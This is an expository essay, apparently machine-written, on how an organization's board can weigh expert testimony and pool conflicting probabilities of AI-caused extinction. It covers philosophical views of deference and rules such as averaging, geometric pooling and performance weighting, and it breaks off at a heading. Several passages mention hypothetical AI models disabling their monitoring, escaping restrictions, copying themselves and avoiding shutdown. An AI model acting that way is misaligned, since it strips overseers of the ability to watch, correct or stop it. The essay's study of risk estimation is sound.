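A layperson who knows something relevant that the expert doesn't should believe what the expert would believe after learning it. For example, if a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that someone is seeding the clouds, the person seeding them should adopt the higher figure the forecaster would give if she knew.

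The board can test whether its advisers disagree because they have different information. It can tell each one the other's estimate and reasons, which they may not know, and ask for new figures. If Omar has seen an unreleased model break out of its restrictions in a test and Ruth hasn't, her estimate may rise sharply when she learns of it. If they have the same information and still say 2% and 30%, they differ in judgment. Rosenberg and colleagues ran roughly this experiment in their adversarial collaboration, and eight weeks of shared reading and argument barely narrowed the gap between the two sides. Most of the disagreement about extinction therefore seems to be a matter of judgment.

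The board can safely defer to experts much more on information than on judgment. If Omar reports that a model disabled its monitoring last month, the trustees have little reason to substitute their own opinion, provided they think he is honest and was in a position to know. But his 30% estimate also depends on how he weighs such incidents against everything else that could happen by 2100, and nobody has a track record of doing that well.

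### Authorities and advisers

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference. Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that, on Zagzebski's view, an authority's belief gives a layperson a reason that replaces the layperson's own reasons. The layperson still has those reasons but stops weighing them, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't also consider the cost of a ticket.

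The main argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an adviser answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a trustee answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 42% of questions. A trustee who always follows the adviser is right 90% of the time, but one who keeps their own answer in a quarter of the disagreements is right only 82.5% of the time. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only 75% of the time, so they are right about 63% of the time.

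Lackey replies that a layperson can do even better by following the authority except when the authority is clearly wrong. If the trustee could recognize one in ten of the adviser's mistakes without rejecting any correct advice, the trustee would be right 91% of the time. But to recognize mistakes, the trustee must keep using the reasons that Zagzebski says the authority's belief should replace. Zagzebski accepts that patients may stop treating a doctor as an authority if the doctor tells them to take 4,000 pills an hour, but they can see this is absurd only by comparing the instruction with what they already know about pills.

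Replacing one's own reasons with an authority's judgment is also risky if the authority turns out to be unreliable. A foundation that listened only to Omar for five years and then lost confidence in him would have little other evidence to rely on.

If Ruth and Omar are both authorities, the board has to accept two incompatible estimates or neither, because Zagzebski rules out weighing the support for each. Her defenders could reply that the board should first decide which adviser is the real authority and then stop weighing. But that choice is the hard part, and a board only 55% sure it had chosen correctly would be foolish to ignore the other adviser.

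Lackey instead proposes treating experts as advisers, whose testimony is always evidence to weigh with everything else. She compares them to expert witnesses at a trial. Jurors hear competing experts from the prosecution and the defense, and nobody tells them to adopt one expert's opinion without question. On this view, the board benefits from hearing both Ruth and Omar because it gets more evidence than it would from either alone.

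An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, a cancer specialist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows the diagnosis is correct, but only because a reliable colleague mentioned it. She hasn't seen the test results, so she can't explain the diagnosis or respond to a challenge. A consultant who tells a board that "experts put the risk at 5%" but can't say which experts or what they were asked is in a similar position.

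One objection is that laypeople know too little to weigh what an expert tells them. Lackey answers that they can still weigh evidence of the expert's reliability, and that this evidence may be strong enough to make deference almost automatic. She is less convincing when she suggests that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can tell who explains things better or listens more carefully. Those qualities will help the trustees understand the dispute, but an adviser who has them can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

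Under the adviser model, the trustees would use Bayes' rule to update their own estimate. Suppose they start with a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction. They think someone like Ruth is half as likely to give an estimate as low as 2% if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, and someone like Omar is twice as likely to give one as high as 30%. The likelihood ratios of 0.5 and 2 cancel, so the trustees stay at 5%. If they then decide that Omar would probably have said 30% in either case, and lower his ratio to 1.2, their estimate falls to about 3%. Unlike the copying rule, this method gives one consistent answer, but the answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. Trustees who started at 20% would stay there with the first pair of ratios and fall to about 13% with the second.

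A public body has an additional reason to treat experts as advisers rather than authorities. In *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, Ward (2016) examines English law on expert evidence and argues that only a weak form of deference is appropriate where people can publicly justify their reliance on experts. A regulator can defend a decision by explaining why it gave Omar's testimony more weight than Ruth's, but saying that it had stopped considering its own reasons would be a poor defense.

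### Experts who doubt themselves

The copying rule has another flaw, even when the board has only one adviser. Good experts are often unsure that they are the right people to trust. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest and show that nobody can consistently copy all their opinions. Suppose Ruth is 70% sure that she is the best-informed person on the subject. When the trustees ask what to believe if she is, they must be 100% sure of it under that supposition, but copying her would make them only 70% sure.

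Ned Hall and other philosophers proposed fixing this by adopting the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Someone who always gives 80% probability to whichever of two possibilities is false can qualify as an expert under this rule, because learning that these are the expert's probabilities would also reveal which possibility is true. But anyone who let this person choose their bets would lose every time.

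Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference through decisions. People defer to an expert if, whatever decision they face, they would rather make it with the expert's probabilities than with their own. The aims remain their own. This turns out to be equivalent to a condition on estimates. For any quantity X and any threshold t:

expected value of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t ≥ t

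So a non-expert who learns that the expert's estimate is high should make a high estimate too, though the two needn't match. The condition is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure. It can also apply to a single topic. For example, people may trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

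An organization can defer to an expert without copying her probabilities. Suppose it rains on 70% of the days when a forecaster says 75% and on all the days when she says 100%, and she says 75% five times as often. Then across all the days when she says at least 75%, it rains 75% of the time. If her low forecasts are equally good, someone who knows nothing else about the weather should prefer betting with her probabilities to betting with their own, even though they should lower her 75% to 70% once they hear it. Similarly, a board can consider an AI-risk forecaster far better than itself and still correct for a known tendency to exaggerate or underestimate.

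Before the trustees hear any figures, they can consistently prefer both Ruth's and Omar's probabilities to their own. The theory doesn't determine which adviser to follow afterwards, but whether the trustees need to choose depends on the decision. If a grant is worth making whenever the risk exceeds 1%, both advisers' figures support it and their disagreement doesn't matter. If the threshold is 10%, only Omar's figure supports it, so the trustees need another way to choose.

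### What the debate about peers adds

Philosophers debate how two equally capable people should respond when they disagree. Elga defends the equal weight view, which says each should think the other just as likely to be right. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch the same finish, and each is confident that a different horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right in every such dispute, then after many disputes that friend could conclude that they were the better judge without checking any results. Elga thinks that would be absurd.

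Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose two people have the same evidence, and one gives a hypothesis 80% and the other 20%. If the evidence supports 20%, Kelly sees no reason why the person who read it correctly should move as far as the one who misread it. Kelly also objects that the view makes reasonable beliefs too easy to acquire. Two people who badly misread evidence that supports only 30%, and arrive at 70% and 90%, would count as reasonable once they met and agreed on 80%. On Kelly's total evidence view, people should take account of both the original evidence and everyone's opinions about it.

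The trustees are not Ruth's or Omar's peers, so much of this dispute doesn't apply to them. Kelly grants that if someone can't see the evidence, and knows only that two equally well-informed people say 20% and 80%, a credence of 50% is at least as reasonable as any other. The same reasoning gives the trustees 16%, the midpoint of Ruth's and Omar's estimates, and the rival views agree in this case. But the 16% depends on the advisers being equally well informed and the board having no other relevant evidence. Boards usually have some, such as estimates from other groups of experts. The midpoint is therefore a reasonable place to start, though there are other ways to combine two probabilities.

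Another part of the debate does apply to outsiders. In *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, Christensen (2011) argues that people should assess an opponent's credentials without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. A trustee breaks this rule if they hear Omar's "30%", find it ridiculous and conclude that he must be an alarmist.

People can avoid the rule's effect without noticing. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so even when Ann sets aside her views on abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. Elga accepts this, and it explains how people can give their peers equal weight and still keep their political convictions. It may also explain why sceptical and concerned AI experts dismiss each other so readily, since they too disagree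 about many related questions. A trustee who has always thought the technology industry exaggerates may feel entitled to discount Omar for the same reason. But unless the trustee has good grounds for that opinion, they are just preferring the expert who agrees with them.

### How modest to be

At a 2018 conference in San Francisco, Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, and Oliver Habryka, who designs online discussion platforms, debated how far people should defer. Lewis argued for extreme modesty. He would identify the groups of experts relevant to a question, weigh them, and move his credence to an idealized version of their consensus. He would give his own impression no more weight than that of any other equally informed person.

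In his best argument, Lewis asks people to imagine their own research as someone else's. Suppose a stranger searches the web for two hours and announces that Iraq has no chemical weapons. Lewis says a listener should barely change their mind, since thousands of people have studied the question for much longer. The two hours are no better as evidence if you did the searching yourself. A trustee who feels sure that Ruth is right after a weekend of reading about AI should consider how much the same reading by a colleague would impress them.

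Habryka agreed with much of this in principle but thought the hard part is deciding whose consensus counts. For example, most theologians and philosophers of religion say that God exists, while most philosophers say that he doesn't. Habryka also thought that experts' methods vary enormously and that small differences in method, such as whether someone makes simple numerical estimates, have large effects on accuracy. So he would rather find out how particular people reached their opinions than trust the average of a field. Lewis admitted that people can adjust whom they count as experts until they get the answer they want, but he still thought most would do better by deferring than by relying on their own judgment.

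Habryka's point is especially strong for AI risk, where estimates range from under 1% to 25% depending on the group. A board can't use an idealized consensus until somebody decides who belongs to it. Lewis's argument still holds against the usual alternative, which is for trustees to rely on their own first impressions. Together, the two arguments suggest that a board should put most of its limited effort into choosing experts and asking about their methods, and very little into forming its own opinion of the technical arguments.

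Lewis and Habryka largely agreed that people who want to understand a subject have to form opinions and argue for them, even if they would defer to others when they had to bet. To keep the two separate, a foundation can ask its program officers for both their own estimate of a risk and the probability they think the foundation should act on. If the two figures always match, the officers are either never thinking for themselves or never deferring.

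### When an outsider may depart from expert opinion

Laypeople have good reason not to defer to an expert who is speaking outside their field. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce ties expertise to a particular domain and argues that experts are people who can advance that domain. An estimate of extinction risk covers several domains, so the board can ask each adviser to break their estimate into parts. Suppose Ruth gives a 20% chance that people will build systems able to escape control, and a 10% chance that, if they do, society will fail to prevent extinction. Omar gives 60% and 50%. Multiplying each adviser's two figures gives their original estimates of 2% and 30%.

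| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| People build systems able to escape control | 20% | 60% |
| Society then fails to prevent extinction | 10% | 50% |
| Extinction | 2% | 30% |

The advisers differ by a factor of three on the first row, where both have relevant expertise. They differ by a factor of five on the second, which depends largely on how governments, companies and the public would respond, a subject neither adviser studies. If people who do study it persuade the board that 20% is reasonable for the second row, the board's estimate of the probability of extinction will be between 4% and 12%. This narrows the gap from fifteenfold to threefold, and the board overrules its advisers only on a question outside their expertise.

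Sometimes a layperson can also see that an expert has made a mistake. Elga borrows Christensen's example of two friends who work out what each owes for a modest dinner, where one says $28 and the other $280. The friend who got $28 can be confident of being right, even if the two are usually equally good at arithmetic. Experts on AI make mistakes of this kind too. If Omar says that he got 30% by multiplying four steps of 70% each, a trustee with a calculator can find that the product is 24%. An expert might also give extinction from loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI of any kind, or misstate what a survey's respondents were asked. In each case the trustee should correct the error and ask the expert about it. Correcting Omar's arithmetic lowers his estimate to 24% but doesn't show that Ruth is right.

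Kelly gives a good reason to stay humble even when a mistake seems obvious. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to several colleagues, each of whom independently declares it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident in the proof, even though it is correct. A trustee who thinks they have found a flaw in the case for or against AI risk should therefore ask several experts about it, and become less confident if experts on both sides say it isn't a flaw.

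Finding a claim absurd isn't enough to show that it is wrong. Elga trusts such a reaction only as far as similar reactions have been right before, and on AI they have a poor record. In 2024, many trustees would have laughed at the forecast that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, but the forecast was correct.

Outsiders have the most freedom to judge for themselves when the disagreement is about values. Lackey disagrees with the philosopher Bernard Williams's claim that "There are, notoriously, no ethical experts", and points out that most American hospitals have an ethics consultant. But these consultants mainly help doctors and families think through their options, and rarely tell them what to do. Lackey also cites Sarah McGrath, who argues that moral expertise is hard to identify because there is no independent check on who gets moral questions right, as there is for eclipse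 forecasts.

Experts often express a probability and a value judgment in the same sentence. If Ruth says, "The risk is only 2%, so it isn't worth your money", the trustees can accept the 2% and reject the rest. Whether a 2% chance of extinction justifies spending money that would otherwise buy malaria nets depends partly on what the money would achieve, which experts can help estimate. It also depends on how much the trustees care about people alive now compared with people who might live later, and Ruth's knowledge of AI gives her no special authority on that.

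## Ways to combine conflicting probabilities

A board that has decided how much to trust each adviser may still need a single number for a budget or a premium. It can get one by pooling, which means using a rule to combine several people's probabilities into one. Suppose the foundation's board has five advisers, trusts them equally, and asks each how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. They answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 60%.

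| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the probabilities and divide by five | 18.2% |
| Median | Take the middle probability | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds, take the fifth root and convert back to a probability | 4.6% |
| Multiplied odds | Multiply the odds and convert back to a probability | About 1 in 3.8 million |

The arithmetic mean of the advisers' answers is four times the geometric mean. If the foundation's threshold for redirecting its budget is a 10% risk, it will redirect the budget if it uses the arithmetic mean but not if it uses any of the other rules. Tammet, Järv and Draheim prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) that when two people give probabilities, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the multiplied odds all fall on the same side of 50%. But decisions about catastrophes usually depend on much lower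 thresholds, where the rules can disagree.

Tammet and his co-authors show that each rule for combining probabilities suits a particular relationship between the sources, so a board should choose its rule by asking why its advisers disagree.

### Means, medians and zeros

The arithmetic mean is the simplest case of a weighted average:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is an expert's probability, and the weights w add up to 1. This rule is correct when one of several pictures of the situation applies and nobody knows which. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the chance is 55%. Similarly, if the board thinks that exactly one adviser has the right picture of AI, and that each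 adviser is equally likely to have it, its answer should be 18.2%.

The mean is flawed because high answers influence it far more than low ones. The adviser who says 60% contributes 12 of the 18.2 percentage points, but if the adviser who says 0.1% switched to one in a million, the mean would still be 18.2%.

If trustees hear the advisers one at a time and split the difference after each, their final estimate depends on the speaking order and differs from the mean. They end at 37% if the advisers speak from the lowest estimate to the highest, and at 6% in the reverse order. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, count this dependence on order among the main objections to averaging. Trustees can avoid it by writing down all the estimates and averaging them once.

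The median is a good choice if the board suspects that a few answers are typing errors or misreadings, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the other answers are. For the same reason, it leaves out real information. If the two most worried advisers had said 90% and 99%, the median would still be 5%.

The geometric mean works with odds instead of probabilities:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

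Geometric pooling works well when experts have read the same evidence and misjudged its strength by random factors, with some doubling the correct odds and others halving them. Multiplying the odds and taking the root then cancels the errors. It also gives low probabilities more weight than averaging does. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests this extra weight may be why geometric pooling typically does better than averaging on real data.

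Taking low probabilities seriously is a mistake if the experts didn't mean them precisely. If the lowest adviser says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean falls from 4.6% to 1.2%. If that adviser says zero, the mean is zero, whatever the other four say. Few people can tell one in a thousand from one in a million by introspection, and the experiment by Karger and colleagues showed how much such answers depend on the question's format.

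Zeros do occur in practice. According to a comment on the forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a few participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, perhaps as shorthand for a very low number. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the geometric mean was unusable on the 2023 survey of AI researchers because, for nearly every year, many of the curves fitted to the researchers' forecasts were indistinguishable from 0 or 1.

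One remedy is to replace extreme answers with less extreme ones, which statisticians call winsorizing. If the board treats any answer below 1% as 1%, the geometric mean of its five answers rises to 7.1%. With a 10% floor, it rises to 18.9%, close to the arithmetic mean. Adamczewski similarly found that averaging the survey data gave roughly the same results as a geometric mean that excluded everything below 10% or above 90%. He decided against winsorizing for headline results because the choice of floor is subjective and changes the answer so much.

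### Updating on new evidence

Suppose the board now learns of a test result that everyone agrees is three times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. If each adviser updates and the board averages the new figures, it gets 29.7%. If the board instead updates its old average of 18.2%, it gets 40.1%. With averaging, then, the order of the steps changes the result. Using the geometric mean of the advisers' odds gives 12.7% in either order, because tripling every adviser's odds also triples the geometric mean.

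*Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes that people have used this property to argue that geometric pooling is superior, but that it doesn't apply when each source has separate data. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) adds that, under one technical condition, geometric pooling is the only kind that gives the same result whether updating happens before or after pooling and leaves a probability unchanged when all the experts agree on it.

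The two averages differ because the test result is also evidence about which adviser is right, since it was less surprising to the adviser who said 60% than to the one who said 0.1%. If the board adjusts each adviser's weight in proportion to how likely the result was on that adviser's views, the most worried adviser's weight rises from 20% to 32%, and the average of the updated answers also becomes 40.1%. Averaging is therefore consistent as long as the board treats the weights as probabilities that each adviser is right and updates them along with the answers.

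Geometric pooling is inconsistent in a different way, because its result can depend on how the outcomes are grouped. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 21%. One gives 20% to AI systems escaping control and 1% to terrorists using AI, and the other gives the reverse. If the board pools their probabilities for catastrophe as a whole, it gets 21%. If it pools "escape", "terrorism" and "neither" separately, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, the two dangers get about 5.1% each, or 10.2% together, which is about half the probability both advisers gave. Averaging gives 21% with either grouping.

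In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) cites his earlier proof that if a group uses anything other than a weighted average, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. Here that alternative is 10.5% for each danger and 79% for neither, which both advisers would expect to be more accurate than the geometric result by the usual measures.

No formula avoids both inconsistencies unless it copies one expert. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that some statisticians think this doesn't matter. Among them are Genest and Zidek, whose *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) is a standard survey of the subject. They argued that a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief, so it needn't behave like one. This defense is fair if the figure only describes a group. But a board that acts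 on the figure is using it as its own belief, and would have trouble explaining why the risk is 21% in one chapter of its report and 10% in another.

### When the answer should be more extreme than any expert's

Means, medians and geometric means always lie between the lowest and highest answers, but sometimes the right answer doesn't. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from Christensen in which a doctor is 97% sure of a dosage and an equally qualified colleague, working separately, is 96% sure of the same one. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the colleague's answer is obviously good news. Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead. For two people with probabilities p and q:

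pooled probability = pq ÷ [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The doctor's confidence then rises to about 99.9%. Two experts who each say 70% yield 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

The formula is correct if both experts started at 50% and then found independent evidence. An expert who moved from 50% to 70% must have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. If both experts made that move, their evidence has a combined ratio of 49 to 9, which raises the starting 50% to 84%. This is higher than either expert's estimate because each had seen only their own evidence. On this view, a rule that returns 70% when both experts say 70% fails to count the second expert's evidence.

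The formula needs a correction when the experts didn't start at 50%. In another of their examples, friends in Southern California, where it is sunny on 80% of days, are planning a day at the beach. If two of them say there is an 80% chance of sun, they have merely repeated the local average, yet the simple formula gives 94%. For n experts who share a starting point, the corrected rule is:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) ÷ (starting odds)^(n − 1)

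This gives 80% for the beach. For the foundation's five advisers, it gives 0.2% if they all started at 10%, 3.4% if they started at 5%, and 96% if they started at 1%. As with Ruth's and Omar's estimates, the result depends heavily on the advisers' starting probabilities, which the board may not know.

The result also depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. Suppose Alice says that Bob's birthday is either April 8 or April 9, with equal probability. A listener who knows nothing about the date starts at 1 in 365 for April 8. If the listener applies the simple formula to the question "Is it April 8?", the probability stays at 1 in 365, as though Alice had said nothing. The formula gives the right answer, 50%, only if the listener applies it to all 365 days together.

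*Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Dietrich and List with the general principle that geometric pooling is better when experts share the same information, and multiplication is better when each has private information. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use multiplication to resolve disagreements between experts. Multiplication would suit a board that hears from two teams who separately tested the same AI model by different methods and each concluded that the model would probably disable its monitoring.

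The formula fits extinction risk much less well. Rosenberg and colleagues traced most of the disagreement they studied to different starting assumptions rather than private evidence, and experts who start from different assumptions don't meet the formula's conditions. If the board is mainly unsure whose assumptions are right, a weighted average is the better model, even though it gives a higher probability than the other rules.

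### Extremizing

Extremizing is a milder way of allowing for private information. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the odds and raises it to a power γ (the Greek letter gamma) greater than 1:

pooled odds = (geometric mean of odds)^γ

For two experts, γ = 2 is the same as multiplying their odds. With γ = 1.5, two estimates of 70% combine to give 78%. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. The usual explanation is that each forecaster lacks some information the others have and so stays too close to 50%.

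If the experts have all used the same evidence, extremizing counts it more than once. When two doctors read the same scan and both say 70%, the combined probability should stay at about 70%. When the experts' evidence only partly overlaps, Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving each expert an exponent that reflects how much independent evidence the group has. Five experts who each say 70% yield 99% if they are fully independent. If their opinions count as only three independent ones, each gets an exponent of 3/5 and the result is 93%. An organization can work out how many independent opinions the group counts as from its estimate of how strongly the experts' errors are correlated.

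Extremizing also moves every answer away from 50%, which is a poor reference point for a rare event. With γ = 2, the five advisers' geometric mean falls from 4.6% to 0.2%. But if the board thinks an expert with no special evidence would say 1%, the advisers' 4.6% is above the reference point, and doubling its distance from 1% (measured in logarithms of the odds) raises it to 19%. Extremizing can therefore make the same moderate risk look negligible or alarming, depending on the reference point. Since experts on extinction share most of their evidence and don't agree on a reference point, a board should not extremize their estimates.

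### Weighting experts by performance

An organization can give some experts more weight than others. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method, often called the Classical Model, that weights experts by how well they do on test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the analysts do or soon will. The experts also answer the questions the client cares about. For each question, they give a range that they think has, for example, a 90% chance of containing the true value.

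The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. The accuracy score measures whether the true values fall outside the expert's ranges more often than would happen by chance. If an expert's 90% ranges were sound, seven or more misses out of ten would happen only about once in 110,000 tries. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well by making theirs extremely wide. Each expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts below a minimum level of accuracy get no weight. The analysts then take a weighted average.

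The test is useful because many experts fail it. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate.

Testing whether the weights improve forecasts is harder, because clients usually consult experts about things that nobody will observe. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that multiplies accuracy by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about 0.1% of the time.

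Cooke has an obvious interest in the result, and earlier checks by other researchers were less favorable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these checks were biased against performance weighting because they removed one test question at a time.

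Even in their own results, the advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but only about 75% as statistically accurate. An insurer that worries more about overconfident forecasts than vague ones could reasonably keep equal weights.

For an unprecedented event, the main difficulty is finding test questions where the people who answer well also tend to be right about the question that matters. An insurer estimating next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud can test its experts on last quarter's unpublished figures. Nobody has comparable questions for extinction. Forecasts of AI progress are the most obvious candidates, but in the 2022 tournament, forecasting accuracy had almost no relationship with estimates of risk by 2100.

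Weights based on such questions could still change the pooled estimate a lot for no good reason. Suppose the test eliminates the foundation's most and least worried advisers and gives weights of 50%, 30% and 20% to those who said 1%, 5% and 25%. The pooled estimate is then 7%. If the advisers who said 1% and 25% swap weights, it rises to about 14%.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

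Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method that needs no test questions. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

In one example, people answer whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict how others will answer. Most say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect most people to get it wrong. On average, people therefore predict a higher share of "yes" votes than there actually is, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help because the two groups are about equally confident.

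The theory behind the method compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People who know these shares, but not which world they live in, will predict a share between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share will be 60%, which is less than they predicted.

In experiments on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The art results show how it can find the right answer when only a well-informed minority gives it. An average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Most of them knew that expensive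 works are rare, and a majority vote counted that shared knowledge once for every voter.

Prelec and colleagues point out that their method, unlike a betting market, can handle questions that nobody will ever settle. But all their experiments used questions with known answers, and they concede that the method may select the wrong answer if the available evidence is misleading.

The predictions are a further weakness when the method is applied to AI risk. If 40% of researchers said that the chance of extinction exceeds 10%, but researchers on average predicted that only 25% would say so, the method would side with the worried minority. That minority may know something the others don't, but worried people may also keep quiet at work, leading their colleagues to underestimate how many there are. People have a rough idea of how common a mistake about Philadelphia is, but nobody has seen how AI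 researchers vote when the danger is real and when it isn't, so they have little basis for the predictions the theory requires. Campaigners could also manipulate the result by predicting a very low share for their own side, though organizers can discourage this by rewarding accurate predictions.

### When opinion forms two clusters

Suppose six experts put a risk at 1% and five put it at 50%. The mean is 23%, the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 8%, and the median is 1%. If one expert moves from the lower group to the higher one, the median rises to 50%. A board that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right can defend 23% as its own estimate, but it would be false to report that experts think the risk is about 23%, because none of them does.

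Adamczewski found something similar in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents' probabilities that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2080 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 1, and the same was true for 2100. The published forecast, an average that reaches 50% only in 2116, makes the field look unsure, when many of its members were close to certain in opposite directions. The clusters may be somewhat exaggerated, because each respondent gave only three figures and analysts fitted a curve to them. In one case, the curve gave 99.98% where the respondent had said 90%.

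Adamczewski recommends always reporting the spread of answers. When he combined the survey's questions about tasks and occupations, the median probability of full automation by 2048 was 20%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 60%. For 2103 the median was 80%, and the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. Quoting only the medians would hide most of the disagreement.

However, a range doesn't show clusters. The middle half of the eleven experts' answers runs from 1% to 50%, so a reader would assume that some fall in between. With so few experts, the simplest solution is to print every answer. With hundreds, the organization can plot the answers and, if there are two humps, report how many people are in each, what range each covers and how the groups differ in background. For the eleven experts, it could write, "Six of our eleven experts put the risk at about 1% and five at about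 50%; none gave a figure in between."

The organization can then ask both clusters for conditional probabilities, to find out what divides them. They might answer like this:

| | Lower cluster | Higher cluster |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses the best human experts in every field by 2040 | 40% | 80% |
| Extinction if it does | 2% | 60% |
| Extinction if it does not | 0.3% | 10% |
| Extinction overall | 1% | 50% |

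Disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounts for little of the gap between the clusters. If the lower cluster adopted the higher cluster's 80% on that question and kept its other answers, its overall estimate would rise only to 1.7%. If it kept its own 40% and adopted the higher cluster's two conditional estimates, its overall estimate would rise to 30%.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in economic forecasts. Experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. If the board's experts are similar, most of their disagreement will remain even when the report gives a separate probability for fast and slow progress. The board would learn more from a scenario based on what the experts mainly dispute, such as whether developers find a reliable way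 to keep very capable systems under control.

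## How an organization turns expert opinion into a position and a decision

Trustees who start by looking up estimates can easily choose a question, a group of experts and a way of combining their estimates that lead to the figure the trustees already prefer. They can make this harder by working in a fixed order and writing down each choice before they see its effect.

### From a question to a recorded range

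The foundation's trustees start by choosing a question with a date. They ask whether AI will cause human extinction, or permanently disempower humanity, by the end of 2100. No expert can choose the question for them, because it depends on what the foundation exists to protect. An insurer would ask whether AI will cause losses above a certain sum before its policies expire.

The trustees then list the kinds of expert who might know something relevant: people who build AI systems, people who study how such systems could escape control, forecasters with a good record, and people who study governments and companies. Which kinds to include is a matter of judgment, but there is strong evidence for making the list before reading any estimates, since the groups' answers differ so widely.

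Next they collect surveys and panels, whose organizers usually know whom they invited, and leave open letters until last. They find four useful figures, but none measures exactly what they want to know.

| Group | Median | How its question differed from the trustees' |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Left out disempowerment, so probably too low |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | 3% | Left out disempowerment, so probably too low |
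| Authors at AI conferences, 2023 | 5% | Had no time limit, so possibly too high |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | Covered every cause, not only AI, so possibly too high |

None of these groups consists mainly of people who study governments and companies, so the trustees record this as a gap. The letters don't change the figures. *Pacing the Frontier* shows that many employees of AI companies want preparations for a slowdown, but someone could sign it while holding any estimate in the table.

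Correcting for selection takes both evidence and judgment. AI Impacts compared the conference authors who answered with those who didn't and found only modest differences, so the trustees keep the 5% and note that the true median could be somewhat lower. Nobody has made such a comparison for the Summit attendees, who chose to work on threats to humanity's survival, so the trustees treat the attendees' 25% as the view of one school of thought.

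Estimates of how much the members of each group share sources are mostly guesswork, but the members probably share enough that a larger group deserves little extra weight. The trustees therefore weight the four groups equally. The average of the medians is 8.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 3.7%. The average suits this case better because the groups seem to differ mainly in their starting assumptions.

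The trustees record the result in a form that their successors could check:

> As of December 2026, we put the probability at about 8%. Estimates from the groups we consulted range from 0.4% to 25%. We gave four groups equal weight. We would raise our figure if independent testers found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. We would lower it if they confirmed a reliable way to keep very capable systems under control. We will review the figure in June 2027.

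### Asking experts directly

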